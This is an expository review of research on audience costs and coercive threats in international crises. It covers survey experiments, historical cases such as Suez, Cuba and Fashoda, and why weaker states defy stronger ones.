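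Unlike in Fearon's 1994 model, the penalty did not grow steadily as the government escalated. It was about 7 points when China backed down after a show of force or after fighting without losses, and 13 points when Chinese soldiers had died. Some of this variation may be chance, but if it is real, a Chinese leader who sends ships or troops may be freer to retreat than one who has only made a verbal threat. Li and Chen suggest that the public gives the government credit for showing strength.

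The invasion scenario does not suit China very well, because its government officially opposes intervening in other countries. The third survey therefore used a promise to join a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was about 9 points higher when China broke the promise than when it stayed out from the start. Of those who disapproved and gave a reason, 62% mentioned damage to China's reputation or credibility.

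Disapproval matters less if people do not act on it. When Li and Chen asked what people would do if they were dissatisfied with foreign policy, 40% said they would do nothing, many because they thought ordinary people's opinions did not count. Another 17% would complain on social media, 11% would complain to the government, and 2% would protest. The samples were younger, better educated and more urban than China's population, so these figures may overstate how many people would speak up.

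Communist Party members punished backing down by about 6 points, compared with 11 among other people. Li and Chen think this casts some doubt on Weeks's claim that regime insiders hold leaders to account. The evidence is weak because the sample included too few party members to rule out chance, and because ordinary members have little in common with the few hundred people who choose China's leaders. No survey has asked those few hundred how they would react.

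Chinese leaders also have several ways to soften the penalty. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises*, found that citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that prove empty. Approval of restraint also rose when official statements linked it to future success or recalled past injustices by foreigners. Foreign governments therefore have reason to take an explicit Chinese threat more seriously than angry but vague language, which may bring Chinese leaders support without committing them to act.

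In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston describe a 2015 experiment about a crisis between China and Japan. They found that Chinese leaders could reduce public opposition to backing down by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting United Nations mediation, or stressing the economic cost of war.

American military threats may make the Chinese public more hostile to compromise. The public threat that commits a democracy's leader to act may therefore also make it harder for an autocracy to give in.

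Leaders can make inaction politically damaging without threatening anyone. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that Chinese leaders who draw attention to a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to take tough action.

There is less evidence from other autocracies. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) cite a 2025 experiment by Smetana as a sign that audience costs exist in Russia too. They add that these costs may not make an autocrat's threats more credible, since citizens cannot punish the leader in a competitive election.

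### What foreign observers believe

A leader's audience costs make a threat more credible only if the target knows about them. In October 2025, Takei and colleagues gave 1,404 Americans a scenario set in 2035, in which a foreign state objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. Some respondents read that the state was a democracy, and others that a dictator ruled it. Its leader either makes no threat or threatens to remove the base by force. The United States keeps the base, and the leader does nothing.

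Respondents then said whether they thought the leader's own people would approve. An empty threat lowered the share who expected approval by 27.1 percentage points for the democracy and 30.0 points for the dictatorship. So Americans expected foreign citizens to punish an empty threat, but no more in the democracy than in the dictatorship.

Before learning how the crisis ended, respondents had also said how likely the state was to attack if the base stayed. The threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship. Chance could easily explain the slightly larger effect for the dictatorship. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect seven or eight points larger for the democracy.

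Respondents may also have expected the equal penalties to have different consequences. The question was about approval, and a person might think a dictator's subjects would be as angry as a democracy's voters but much less able to act on it. The results on credibility avoid this problem, but they do not show why respondents believed the threats. A country that threatens to attack a base may simply seem to care more about it.

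A conjoint experiment by Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2021) is less favourable to democracies. It varied many features of the countries at once to see which ones affected people's judgments. Both American respondents and a group of Israeli politicians thought democracies were more likely than autocracies to back down.

The two experiments are compatible because Takei and colleagues measure how much a threat changes people's expectations, while Kertzer and his co-authors measure how resolved people think a country is overall. Suppose observers think there is a 30% chance that a democracy will fight over some issue and a 40% chance that a dictatorship will. If a public threat adds 22 points in each case, both threats are informative, but the dictatorship's is still more believable, at 62% compared with 52%. A democracy whose voters are reluctant to go to war would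 need a larger audience cost to make its threat equally believable.

It is also hard to show that observers believe public threats because voters would punish a leader for backing down. Several researchers, including Takei in a 2024 study of public and private threats, have assessed the credibility of public threats by assuming that they carry large audience costs. Takei and colleagues now point out that a public threat could be persuasive for another reason, such as the damage that backing down would do to a country's reputation abroad. Comparing public with private threats does not separate these explanations, because making a threat public changes both the audience costs and the risk to reputation.

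Observers may judge a state's resolve more by other things than by its political institutions. In *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, Chubb (2026) used a 2022 survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries to study how they judged China's resolve in a crisis. Those who thought China was militarily and economically powerful also thought it was more resolved, and dislike of China predicted such judgments about as strongly. This correlation does not show that dislike makes people see more resolve. If dislike does have this effect, a signal may work best on the people least willing to compromise.

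Foreigners take some notice of public opinion in China. According to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Vietnamese respondents tended to dismiss Chinese nationalism online as a bluff but found street protests more credible. This fits Weiss's argument, because the government takes a greater risk by allowing street protests. Australians were the most sceptical that Chinese public opinion mattered at all.

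Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, presented 799 international affairs experts with a hypothetical crisis. American, British and Australian analysts were more likely than those in six Indo-Pacific countries to raise their estimate of China's resolve after learning about Chinese public opinion. The same public anger can therefore signal resolve more strongly to some governments than to others.

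### Where elections and a free press might still matter

On this evidence, democracies have no general advantage over autocracies in making believable threats. They may still have an advantage over personalist dictators, whose subordinates cannot punish them for backing down, and over governments so new that foreigners do not know who could punish their leaders. A long-established party leadership may be able to commit itself to a threat just as well as an elected government.

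A free press could still help a democracy, because its leader cannot easily hide a retreat. This matters less if the audience is party officials, who will find out about a retreat even under censorship. It matters more if the audience is the public, since a government that controls the news can keep a foreign concession secret or present its own retreat as patience.

Free expression also makes public anger easier for foreigners to interpret. Weiss argues that foreigners would be more likely to believe in Chinese public anger if people in China could speak without fear of reprisal. In 2012 the Japanese government decided to buy the Senkaku islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. It expected protests but thought the Chinese authorities would contain them. People then demonstrated in more than 200 Chinese cities, and China increased its patrols around the islands. Prime Minister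 Noda admitted that the reaction was larger than expected. Weiss thinks Japan may have underestimated China's resolve partly because Chinese police had restrained protests during a crisis in 2010.

However, control over protest can help an autocrat signal intentions. Because the Chinese government can usually stop a demonstration, foreigners can learn something from its decision to allow one. In a democracy, people can protest without the government's permission, so a demonstration shows what some citizens want but reveals little about what the leader intends.

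Elections may matter most for the kind of information Schultz emphasizes, since a single-party state has no independent opposition to endorse a threat. Takei and colleagues compared a democracy with a dictatorship but did not vary what an opposition or the press said about the threat, so their experiment did not test whether a democratic threat with the opposition's support would be more believable than a dictator's.

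## What historians found in the records of past crises

Letters, cabinet minutes and recorded meetings sometimes show whether real leaders make public threats to bind themselves, and whether the foreign government notices. Survey experiments cannot show either, though they do show that many people disapprove of an empty threat. Schultz recommended research in such records in 2001, after his simulation of the selection effect suggested that counting punished leaders would not settle the matter.

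For audience costs to decide a crisis, a leader must first make a threat clear enough that the public could later tell if the leader broke it. The threat must then make it harder for the leader to back down, and the target must see this and give way because of it. Political scientists use documents to follow a crisis from one of these steps to the next, a method they call process tracing. If the target gave way for some other reason, the case does not support the theory, even though the democracy got what it wanted.

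### Threats with a way out

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) traced these steps in crises after 1945 in which a democracy threatened an autocracy. They chose cases that looked favourable to the theory, with a clear ultimatum or visible political pressure on the leader, and found hardly any sign of audience costs.

"The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" gives four reasons why audience costs rarely mattered in crises after 1945. Leaders avoid threats that would leave them no way out. The public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether the leader is consistent. It also cares about the country's honour, whether or not the leader has made a threat. And autocrats threatened by democracies do not seem to interpret democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

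Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard draw on a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" far more often than they named a military action. When they did issue a clear ultimatum, it was almost always because they were ready to fight anyway.

Leaders have good reason to make vague threats. A leader in a crisis is still finding out how far the opponent will go, and a threat that rules out retreat keeps the leader from acting on what they learn. After a vague threat, the leader can still make excuses, saying that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, or that a boycott was enough to carry it out. But a target that foresees these excuses has less reason to give in.

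### What the public punished

Snyder and Borghard could not find one clear case of a public that opposed military action before the leader threatened it and then punished the leader for not taking it. Such a case would have convinced them, because the public's anger would probably have been about the broken threat. A public that wanted war from the start would resent any retreat, whatever the leader had said.

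The test is hard to pass, and failing it does not prove that threats add nothing to the penalty. Suppose a leader facing a hawkish public would lose 5 points of approval for staying out of a crisis and 20 for threatening force and then backing down. The audience cost is the 15-point difference, but historians see only the 20-point loss. In Kertzer and Brutger's experiments, the objections to backing down came mostly from hawks, so Snyder and Borghard's test looks for audience costs among the people least likely to impose them.

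The Suez crisis of 1956 nearly meets the conditions for the test. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal in July. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, and used the invasion as a pretext for an ultimatum on October 30. It required both armies to withdraw ten miles from the canal within 12 hours, and Egypt to let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. The British and French bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force at the northern end of the canal. They stopped on November 6, after the United States threatened to deny Britain financial help while the pound was in trouble.

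In September, 49% of British respondents opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops, and 34% supported it. When the fighting began, 44% thought military action was wrong and 37% thought it was right. Yet a few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. In December, 53% said it had been right to accept the ceasefire, while 34% would have continued the operation.

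Eden resigned in January 1957. Snyder and Borghard attribute this to ill health, though they allow that some Conservative hawks may have encouraged him to go. His party won a larger majority at the next election. The Labour opposition had attacked him for using force, not for withdrawing. Complaints about the withdrawal came mainly from Conservatives who had wanted a hard line from the beginning, 15 of whom abstained in a vote of confidence.

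Suez is an imperfect example of an empty threat, because Britain and France did attack. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the half-hearted operation had fulfilled the ultimatum. They also point to Tomz's finding that retreating after fighting hurts a leader more than retreating after only making threats. But voters may be more forgiving when an ally forces their leader to stop. Snyder and Borghard make a similar point about the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, whose hawkish critics could not blame him because London had called off the operation.

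President Jimmy Carter lost public support during the Iran hostage crisis, in which he failed to carry out a threat. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, his approval at first rose from 32% to 61%, and 70% of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By January, 58% thought he should have taken stronger action, but he did not say publicly until April that military action was the next step if sanctions did not work. A rescue mission failed a week later, and he made no further attempt to use force.

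The public had therefore turned against Carter's policy before he made the threat he failed to carry out. Snyder and Borghard found many complaints that he was weak or incompetent, but none that his actions did not match his threats to Iran. No pollster asked about that mismatch, however, which weakens this evidence. In November 1980, 8% of voters said the hostages had been the main influence on their choice, but the polls don't show how much of that reflected anger at the policy and how much reflected anger at a broken threat.

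### Twelve great-power crises

The historian Marc Trachtenberg went further back in *Audience Costs* (2012), choosing crises that involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and ended without war. *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of university course notes, lists twelve, from the war scare of 1875 to the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958 to 1962.

For Trachtenberg, audience costs can explain a crisis's outcome only if the opponent understood that the democratic leaders would find it hard to back down because they feared punishment at home. He concludes that democratic leaders generally did not try to create audience costs, that opponents did not infer from public statements that a leader could no longer back down, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

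The Fashoda crisis of 1898 seems at first to support the theory. A small French expedition had occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and Britain demanded that it leave. In October the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the uncompromising correspondence between the two governments. France withdrew the following month. Schultz quoted observers who thought that publishing the correspondence had committed Britain to its position.

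Trachtenberg accepts that Salisbury limited his own options by publishing the diplomatic correspondence on Fashoda. A flood of speeches followed, after which he could not make even minor concessions. But Trachtenberg thinks Salisbury was probably trying to calm the public, since he described English opinion as "extremely overexcited" and hoped that people would be more sober once they knew the facts. Snyder and Borghard add that the pressure to stand firm came before Salisbury committed himself, because the public was furious as soon as it learned about the French expedition and hardliners in the cabinet were already pressing him not to yield.

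It is also doubtful that France gave way because Salisbury could not retreat. Branislav Slantchev, who disagrees with Trachtenberg on much else, accepts that British military moves were what persuaded the French. In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, the longer draft of his reply to Trachtenberg, he disputes Trachtenberg's account of why France tried at all. Trachtenberg regards French policy as irrational because Britain's position had been clear from the start. Slantchev points out that French deputies voted 477 to 18 to fund the expedition. The French could reasonably hope for Russian support and an international conference.

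British signals probably wouldn't have helped if the French were deluded. But if the French were gambling on how much Britain would concede, they could still learn from British behaviour, and they did so by watching the navy.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On September 4, 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba. In mid-October, American aircraft photographed the missile sites. On October 22 Kennedy demanded on television that the Soviets remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them.

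According to audience cost theory, Khrushchev gave way in the Cuban missile crisis because he understood that Kennedy had publicly committed himself to removing the missiles and would be ruined if he accepted them. Historians can check the American half of this explanation unusually well because Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings.

The recordings show that Kennedy worried about breaking a commitment. On October 16 he told his advisers that he should have said the previous month that the United States did not care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had instead said it would not accept them, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. A week later his brother Robert, the attorney general, told him he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed.

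Neither remark is clearly about an audience cost. Kennedy did not say whether the risks came from American voters or from the Soviets, who might conclude that he would back down elsewhere. His brother was talking about the punishment for inaction, which might have been almost as severe if Kennedy had never issued a warning. Before the public knew about the missiles, 70% of Americans wanted tougher measures against Cuba, though not war. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that the administration had issued the September warning in response to domestic politics and had not seriously expected the Soviets to send nuclear weapons. Pressure from hawks had produced the threat, so historians cannot easily separate the punishment for not carrying out the threat from the punishment for defying the hawks.

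Kennedy also had room for manoeuvre. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara observed that the government had promised to act but had not said how, and suggested that surveillance and a blockade might be enough. Kennedy ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. He hid the promise mainly because he did not want allies to think the United States was an unreliable protector, though secrecy would also have protected him from voters. The threat his brother delivered to the Soviet ambassador was also private.

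The Soviet half of the explanation has even less support. Before the September warning, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Khrushchev that missiles in Cuba would cause "a political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead. He seems to have expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any discovery until after the congressional elections in November, by which time the missiles would be ready to fire. Trachtenberg concludes that the more sophisticated Soviet officials understood American politics but that Khrushchev ignored what they knew.

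Most of this evidence concerns Khrushchev's decision to send the missiles, but the theory has to explain why he withdrew them after Kennedy had made a much more public commitment. One piece of evidence comes from the final days of the crisis, when Khrushchev publicly proposed trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. His foreign policy assistant, Oleg Troyanovsky, later recalled that nobody had realized publicity would make the trade harder for the White House. If so, even at the height of the crisis, Soviet leaders were not paying close attention to how public statements restricted Kennedy. They may still have had some awareness that Kennedy could not retreat, but Khrushchev had stronger reasons to settle, including American military superiority in the region and the danger of nuclear war.

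### Costs that nobody pays

In 2012 *Security Studies* published a symposium on Trachtenberg's article, with contributions by Schultz, Jack Levy, Slantchev, Jonathan Mercer, and Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu. Schultz's older argument about selection was already an obvious defence of the theory, since it implies that historians will find few leaders who suffered audience costs.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, argues that Trachtenberg's own evidence supports the theory. Trachtenberg describes leaders who make vague threats and negotiate in secret to keep public opinion from restricting them. They would have no reason to do this if they could break public commitments without penalty. Slantchev also doubts that opponents would ignore commitments that leaders work so hard to avoid.

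These two observations can both be true, because a prime minister knows domestic politics well while a foreign ruler may know little about it. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its actions by its character instead of the pressures on it. Audience costs could therefore worry a leader without impressing the target. Such a leader would have good reason to avoid public commitments, since they would bear the risk without gaining a bargaining advantage.

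Slantchev is more persuasive on individual cases. In 1878 Britain threatened war unless Russia moderated the peace terms it had imposed on the Ottoman Empire. Trachtenberg thinks it hardly mattered whether Prime Minister Benjamin Disraeli could retreat, because he was willing to fight if the terms were unsatisfactory. Slantchev replies that the Russians still had to learn which terms would satisfy him. The evidence that they disregarded British public statements comes from one ambassador, who advised his government not to be provoked by those statements. Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg relies on this ambassador's lack of concern but discounts Gromyko's warning over Cuba. Khrushchev heard Gromyko's advice and rejected it, which is a reason to treat the two differently, but we also need to know what the ambassador's superiors thought.

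During the second Moroccan crisis, in 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, did try to use public opinion, stirring up nationalist feeling to strengthen his bargaining position against France. Germany then accepted a settlement that its public considered humiliating, and the government was badly damaged politically. This is perhaps the clearest example in the debate of a leader raising expectations and suffering for it. But Germany was not a democracy, and the tactic did not get Kiderlen what he wanted.

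Some of the twelve crises may not test the theory. Slantchev notes that in the first Moroccan crisis, in 1905 and 1906, neither side used tactics that risked war. A leader who makes no threat cannot create an audience cost by failing to follow through, so the mechanism's absence there is unsurprising.

Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, doubt that archives can reveal much about leaders' intentions. A leader who plans to use audience costs has good reason not to write the plan down, because voters who learned of it might be less willing to punish the leader for backing down. Other leaders may understand by instinct that voters punish broken promises and never put it into words. Historians also have trouble tracing threats that leaders decided not to make. Gartzke and Lupu suggest testing the theory's assumptions instead, particularly that the public knows enough about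 a crisis to notice when a leader fails to carry out a threat.

They also object to how the critics chose their cases. Trachtenberg, like Snyder and Borghard, looked at the crises where audience costs seemed most likely to matter. That can show whether audience costs have a large effect in such crises, but it does not show that leaders are unable to use them.

These replies defend the claim that audience costs exist, but they offer much less support for the claim that such costs usually help democracies win. If leaders are rarely punished because the theory is true, and careful politicians can be expected to leave no record of audience costs, then nothing a historian finds in the challenger's records could count against the theory. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can observe what happens to those leaders next.

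The target's records offer a better test. An American president may hide a plan to manipulate voters, but Soviet or Egyptian officials had no such reason to hide from each other why they thought the president could not retreat. If audience costs often decide crises, some of these officials should have discussed them. During the Suez crisis, Nasser did follow British politics. Films of a huge antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square led him to cancel his plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. He took the opposition as a sign that Britain was divided, as Schultz's theory predicts, but there is no evidence that he worried Eden could not back down.

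### Two meanings of the same cost

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an audience cost. Snyder and Borghard count only the penalty for failing to carry out a threat. Slantchev suggests a broader possibility, in which leaders persuade the public during a crisis that firmness is necessary and then suffer for going against that opinion. This could happen even if voters didn't care about consistency.

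The two definitions lead to different readings of the 1962 war between India and China. In September 1959 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, began publishing his correspondence with China about their disputed border, and Indians were outraged. Lebow argued that the public anger Nehru had aroused then constrained him. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up the territory.

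Snyder and Borghard reject Nehru's border dispute with China as an example of audience costs. They argue that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and wrongly expected to win a war, not because Nehru had given his word. Nehru also wanted a hard line himself, and he chose to push troops forward into the disputed area at the end of 1960, when public interest had died down. In Slantchev's account, the opposition forced Nehru to publish his correspondence with China after years of secret negotiation, and the reaction made the government refuse concessions it might have made in private.

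Even on Slantchev's account, the commitment did not help India. Going public may have made India's position believable, but China, believing that Nehru would concede nothing, attacked and drove the Indian army back. The broader definition also makes the theory harder to test, because a leader who gives in to a hawkish public looks the same whether the leader or events made the public hawkish.

### Berlin, Denmark and the weight of many cases

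In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min applied statistical learning methods to more than 18,000 declassified American documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, to see how Soviet words and actions affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Material actions influenced that view more than statements did, and private statements influenced it more than public ones.

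This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that going public makes a threat believable. Katagiri and Min argue that public statements are noisier, so officials have trouble identifying the real signals. The Soviet Union was an autocracy, which limits what the result can show about democratic threats. But Weeks cites Khrushchev as an autocrat whose colleagues could remove him, and by her argument his public threats should have been credible in Washington.

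*Politics, Audience Costs, and Signalling* (Jayme Schlesinger and Jack Levy, 2021) examines an earlier broken threat. In July 1863 the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark's rights would have to fight more than Denmark. Prussia and Austria invaded Danish territory in February 1864, and Britain stayed out. The House of Lords passed a motion censuring the government, which survived a similar motion in the Commons by only 18 votes.

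Palmerston's government nearly fell after making an empty threat, but the threat had not deterred anyone. Schlesinger and Levy argue that leaders are often unaware of audience costs until they experience them, and that open disagreement in Britain, including within the governing party, undermined the warning. Punishment that a leader does not foresee cannot discourage bluffing, but it may still affect what that leader or a successor is willing to threaten next time.

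Researchers can combine such different cases through Bayesian reasoning, which compares how likely each piece of evidence would be if the theory were true with how likely it would be if the theory were false. In *The Empirical Evidence of Audience Costs Theory* (2026), Shiping Tang applies this method to the case evidence and calls the result a quasi-meta-analysis. Invented numbers show why the method suits this debate. Suppose a target's records would not mention audience costs in 80% of crises if the theory were true, because officials write down only some of their reasons, and in 95% if it were false. Someone who first gave the theory a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 46% after finding one crisis whose records didn't mention audience costs, and to 15% after finding ten. Finding one crisis whose records did mention them should raise it from 50% to 80%.

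Silence is weak evidence in one crisis but can be strong evidence over many. The calculation assumes that the ten archives are independent. If officials everywhere leave such thoughts out for the same reason, ten silent archives provide little more evidence than one. The result also depends on the 80% figure, which defenders of the theory would put higher and critics lower. Arguing about that number is more productive than treating every silence as a refutation of the theory or as something it predicted.

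Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, similarly distinguish between whether audience costs exist and how large they are. They regard several surveys and statistical studies as consistent with audience costs, but see less evidence that the costs are typically large enough to commit a leader to fight. The historical cases support that judgment. Kennedy worried about his September warning and Palmerston nearly lost office over Denmark, but neither case shows an opponent giving way because a democratic leader could not retreat.

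### When the target was weaker

Most of these crises were between great powers. The target had to judge the military balance and the attitude of allies as well as the challenger's resolve, and any of these can obscure the effect of a public threat. Historians have studied disputes with weak states least, but audience costs might be more useful there, because a weak target mainly doubts that the challenger is willing to act.

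The United States took part in 54 of the crises that Snyder and Borghard surveyed, more than twice as many as any other democracy. They acknowledge that its military power may make its threats credible even without audience costs, and that when power and audience costs predict the same outcome, historians may be unable to tell their effects apart.

In 1994 President Clinton threatened to invade Haiti, whose military rulers had overthrown an elected president. Only 31% of Americans supported intervention. Haitian demonstrators shouted "Mogadishu!" at the approaching Americans, a reminder that Clinton had abandoned a mission in Somalia after light casualties. Haiti's rulers still gave in, but voters probably weren't what made the threat believable, since they were more likely to punish Clinton for invading than for staying out. The invasion force was a more obvious reason for the rulers to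 comply.

In 1979 and 1980, Iran met one of two American demands about the hostages it was holding. Carter warned, publicly and privately, of grave consequences if Iran harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and he sent an aircraft carrier to join the largest fleet in the Indian Ocean since the Second World War. Gary Sick, who worked on the crisis at the National Security Council, believed Iran's leaders took this warning seriously. They toned down their language and held no trials. But Carter's threats did not persuade them to release the hostages. Iranian leaders knew the crisis was hurting his chances of re-election, and they held the hostages until he had left office.

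## Why weaker states defy stronger democracies

Weak states have often refused American demands, as Iran did when it would not release the hostages. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Phil Haun (2015) counts 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. American leaders tried coercion in 23 of them. The target resisted in about half of the 23, and about half of those failures ended only in war.

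The failure rate depends on what counts as coercion. Haun includes limited bombing, so a target that gives way after weeks of air strikes counts as a success. When the United States only threatened force, it failed in 13 of 19 cases. Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) cites three other counts, which put the success rate of American threats at 18%, 29% and 31%. The American record does not seem unusual for a great power. Haun's 2010 dissertation, *On Death Ground*, covers 116 crises between great powers and weak states since 1918, and coercion succeeded in just over half of them.

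The United States achieved its main aims in 20 of the 30 crises Haun studied, sometimes by taking what it had failed to get with threats. A weak state that defies it therefore risks both a war and the loss of what is in dispute. A target can defy a threat because it doubts the challenger will fight, as audience cost theory would suggest, but it can also refuse when it fully believes the threat.

### When the target believes the threat

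In the one-round example used to explain the 1994 model, the target lost 1 if it conceded and 1.5 if there was a war. When the audience cost was above 0.3, every challenger was willing to fight, and the target always conceded.

That example assumed that conceding would end the dispute. Suppose the target expects a further loss, L, after it concedes, because the challenger may make new demands or attack anyway. It then loses 1 + L by conceding. If the target is certain that the challenger will fight, it loses 1.5 by resisting, so it resists whenever L is greater than 0.5. For example, if it sees a 60% chance of a second demand that would mean losing another 1, L is 0.6, and it prefers a certain war, with a loss of 1.5, to a concession with an expected loss of 1.6.

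A larger audience cost for failing to fight cannot change the target's choice to resist, because it can only make the target more certain that resisting will lead to war, and the target is already certain. However angry voters would be about a retreat, the target loses 1.5 by resisting and 1.6 by conceding. The audience cost may even do harm, because it can make backing down worse for the leader than fighting once the target refuses to give in.

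The challenger could instead ask for less, threaten a more damaging war, or persuade the target that L is small. Threatening a more damaging war may fail if it also makes the target expect more demands. Suppose that extra forces raise the target's loss from war from 1.5 to 1.8, but also raise the chance of a second demand from 60% to 90%. The target's expected loss from conceding is then 1.9, so it still resists.

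Voters could make L smaller if they punished leaders for attacking a state that had complied. Pauly notes that Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus recommend public assurances backed by this kind of audience cost. But the experiments on presidents who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it give little reason to rely on voters. Respondents either punished these presidents less than those who made empty threats or did not punish them at all.

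### Resisting now to prevent later demands

A target that gives in may show other states that they can push it around. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that challengers could compensate a target for this damage to its reputation by demanding less or offering something in return. But military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the damage. They then offer too little, and the target resists.

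Sechser's later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, argues that strong states' threats also fail because strong states can take more risks. The following example uses Sechser's model with invented numbers. A challenger demands a share of something worth 100 that belongs to the target. There is a 40% chance that the target is tough and a 60% chance that it is soft, meaning that war would do it three times as much harm as it would do a tough target. The challenger can make a safe demand, which both kinds of target would accept, or a risky one, which only a soft target would accept.

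| | Weaker challenger | Stronger challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's chance of winning a war | 50% | 70% |
| Cost of war to the challenger | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of war to a tough target | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of war to a soft target | 15 | 30 |
| Safe demand | 55 | 80 |
| Risky demand | 65 | 100 |
| Average gain from the risky demand | 51 | 86 |

The weaker challenger makes the safe demand and always succeeds. The stronger one makes the risky demand and fails 40% of the time, but it gains 86 on average, compared with 80 from its own safe demand. Powerful states may therefore succeed less often only because they ask for more, so a low success rate does not show that power is a disadvantage.

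The target's reputation matters if the stronger challenger will make another demand later. Suppose the later dispute matters half as much to the target as the current one. A soft target that gives in now reveals that it is soft, and the challenger will demand 100 next time. If the target can convince the challenger that it is tough by fighting, the next demand will be only 80. Saving 20 in a dispute that matters half as much is worth 10, so a soft target may refuse any demand above 90 now, even though it would have conceded 100 in a final dispute. A challenger that overlooks this and demands 95 risks an avoidable war.

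Sechser's main historical illustration is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a border farther from Leningrad, and he moderated his demands only slightly because he didn't think the Finns would dare to resist. Finland fought for more than three months and ceded more territory than Stalin had first demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Stalin seems to have misjudged Finland's willingness to fight, but the case alone does not show that Finland fought out of concern for its reputation.

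The statistical evidence has the same limitation. Sechser found that targets are more likely to resist challengers that are nearby, that have attacked them before, or that can project power over long distances. All three traits make further demands more likely. But Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro note in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that Sechser acknowledges the data cannot prove that targets resist because they fear those demands.

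Cebul and his co-authors also think a target may resist even with no hope of improving its reputation. If the target expects the challenger to keep making intolerable demands however it responds, it gains nothing by giving in and may as well hold on to what it has. In Sechser's account, by contrast, the target fights because it thinks fighting will reduce later demands.

Haun doubts that fear of later demands explains most refusals, because weak states have conceded in most of these crises since the First World War. Great powers have reassured them by working through coalitions, involving other great powers in the negotiations, and exchanging concessions in stages. Great powers can therefore often reduce this fear enough to reach a deal, but it may still have been strong in the crises where the target refused.

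### Demands that a government could not survive

Haun himself attributes defiance to what the challenger demands in the present dispute. A state will resist giving up homeland territory or control of its foreign policy. Even a modest concession may endanger its government, because rivals at home may see it as weakness and attempt a coup or a revolt. Leaders are unlikely to accept their own destruction under any threat while they can still resist.

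Strong states tend to demand more than a weaker state's government can concede and survive, because war is a good alternative for them. Suppose a challenger would gain 80 by invading but lose 20 in the fighting. It will not settle for less than 60. If the target's government would fall after conceding more than 50, the two states cannot reach a deal. A weaker challenger that expected a net gain of only 30 from war could settle for 40, and the target's government would survive.

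Haun gives two reasons why a strong state would threaten a weaker one even when it expects a refusal. Assembling an invasion force takes time, and the strong state loses little by making a demand in the meantime. A refusal can also help justify a war that the strong state already wants. Haun argues that President George W. Bush was counting on a refusal when he went to the United Nations in September 2002 to demand that Iraq give up its weapons of mass destruction. Before the Security Council could pass a resolution, Bush was already arguing that nobody could trust Saddam Hussein.

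If Haun is right, some failed threats are not evidence about credibility, because the challenger did not want them to work. They still lower the measured success rate, perhaps most for governments that need to justify a war to voters and allies.

The Bosnian Serbs fit Haun's argument well. Between 1992 and 1995 they rejected every peace deal that required them to give up territory, and agreed only after a ground offensive, backed by NATO aircraft, had already taken that land. But Haun acknowledges exceptions around the Second World War, when Czechoslovakia gave up homeland territory to Germany, and Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania gave it up to the Soviet Union.

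More generally, it is hard to know in advance which demands a government could not survive, because almost any concession to a foreign power might embolden a leader's rivals. If researchers treat a government's refusal as evidence that the demand threatened its survival, then using that threat to explain the refusal is circular. Haun's argument is most convincing where there is separate evidence that leaders feared for their position.

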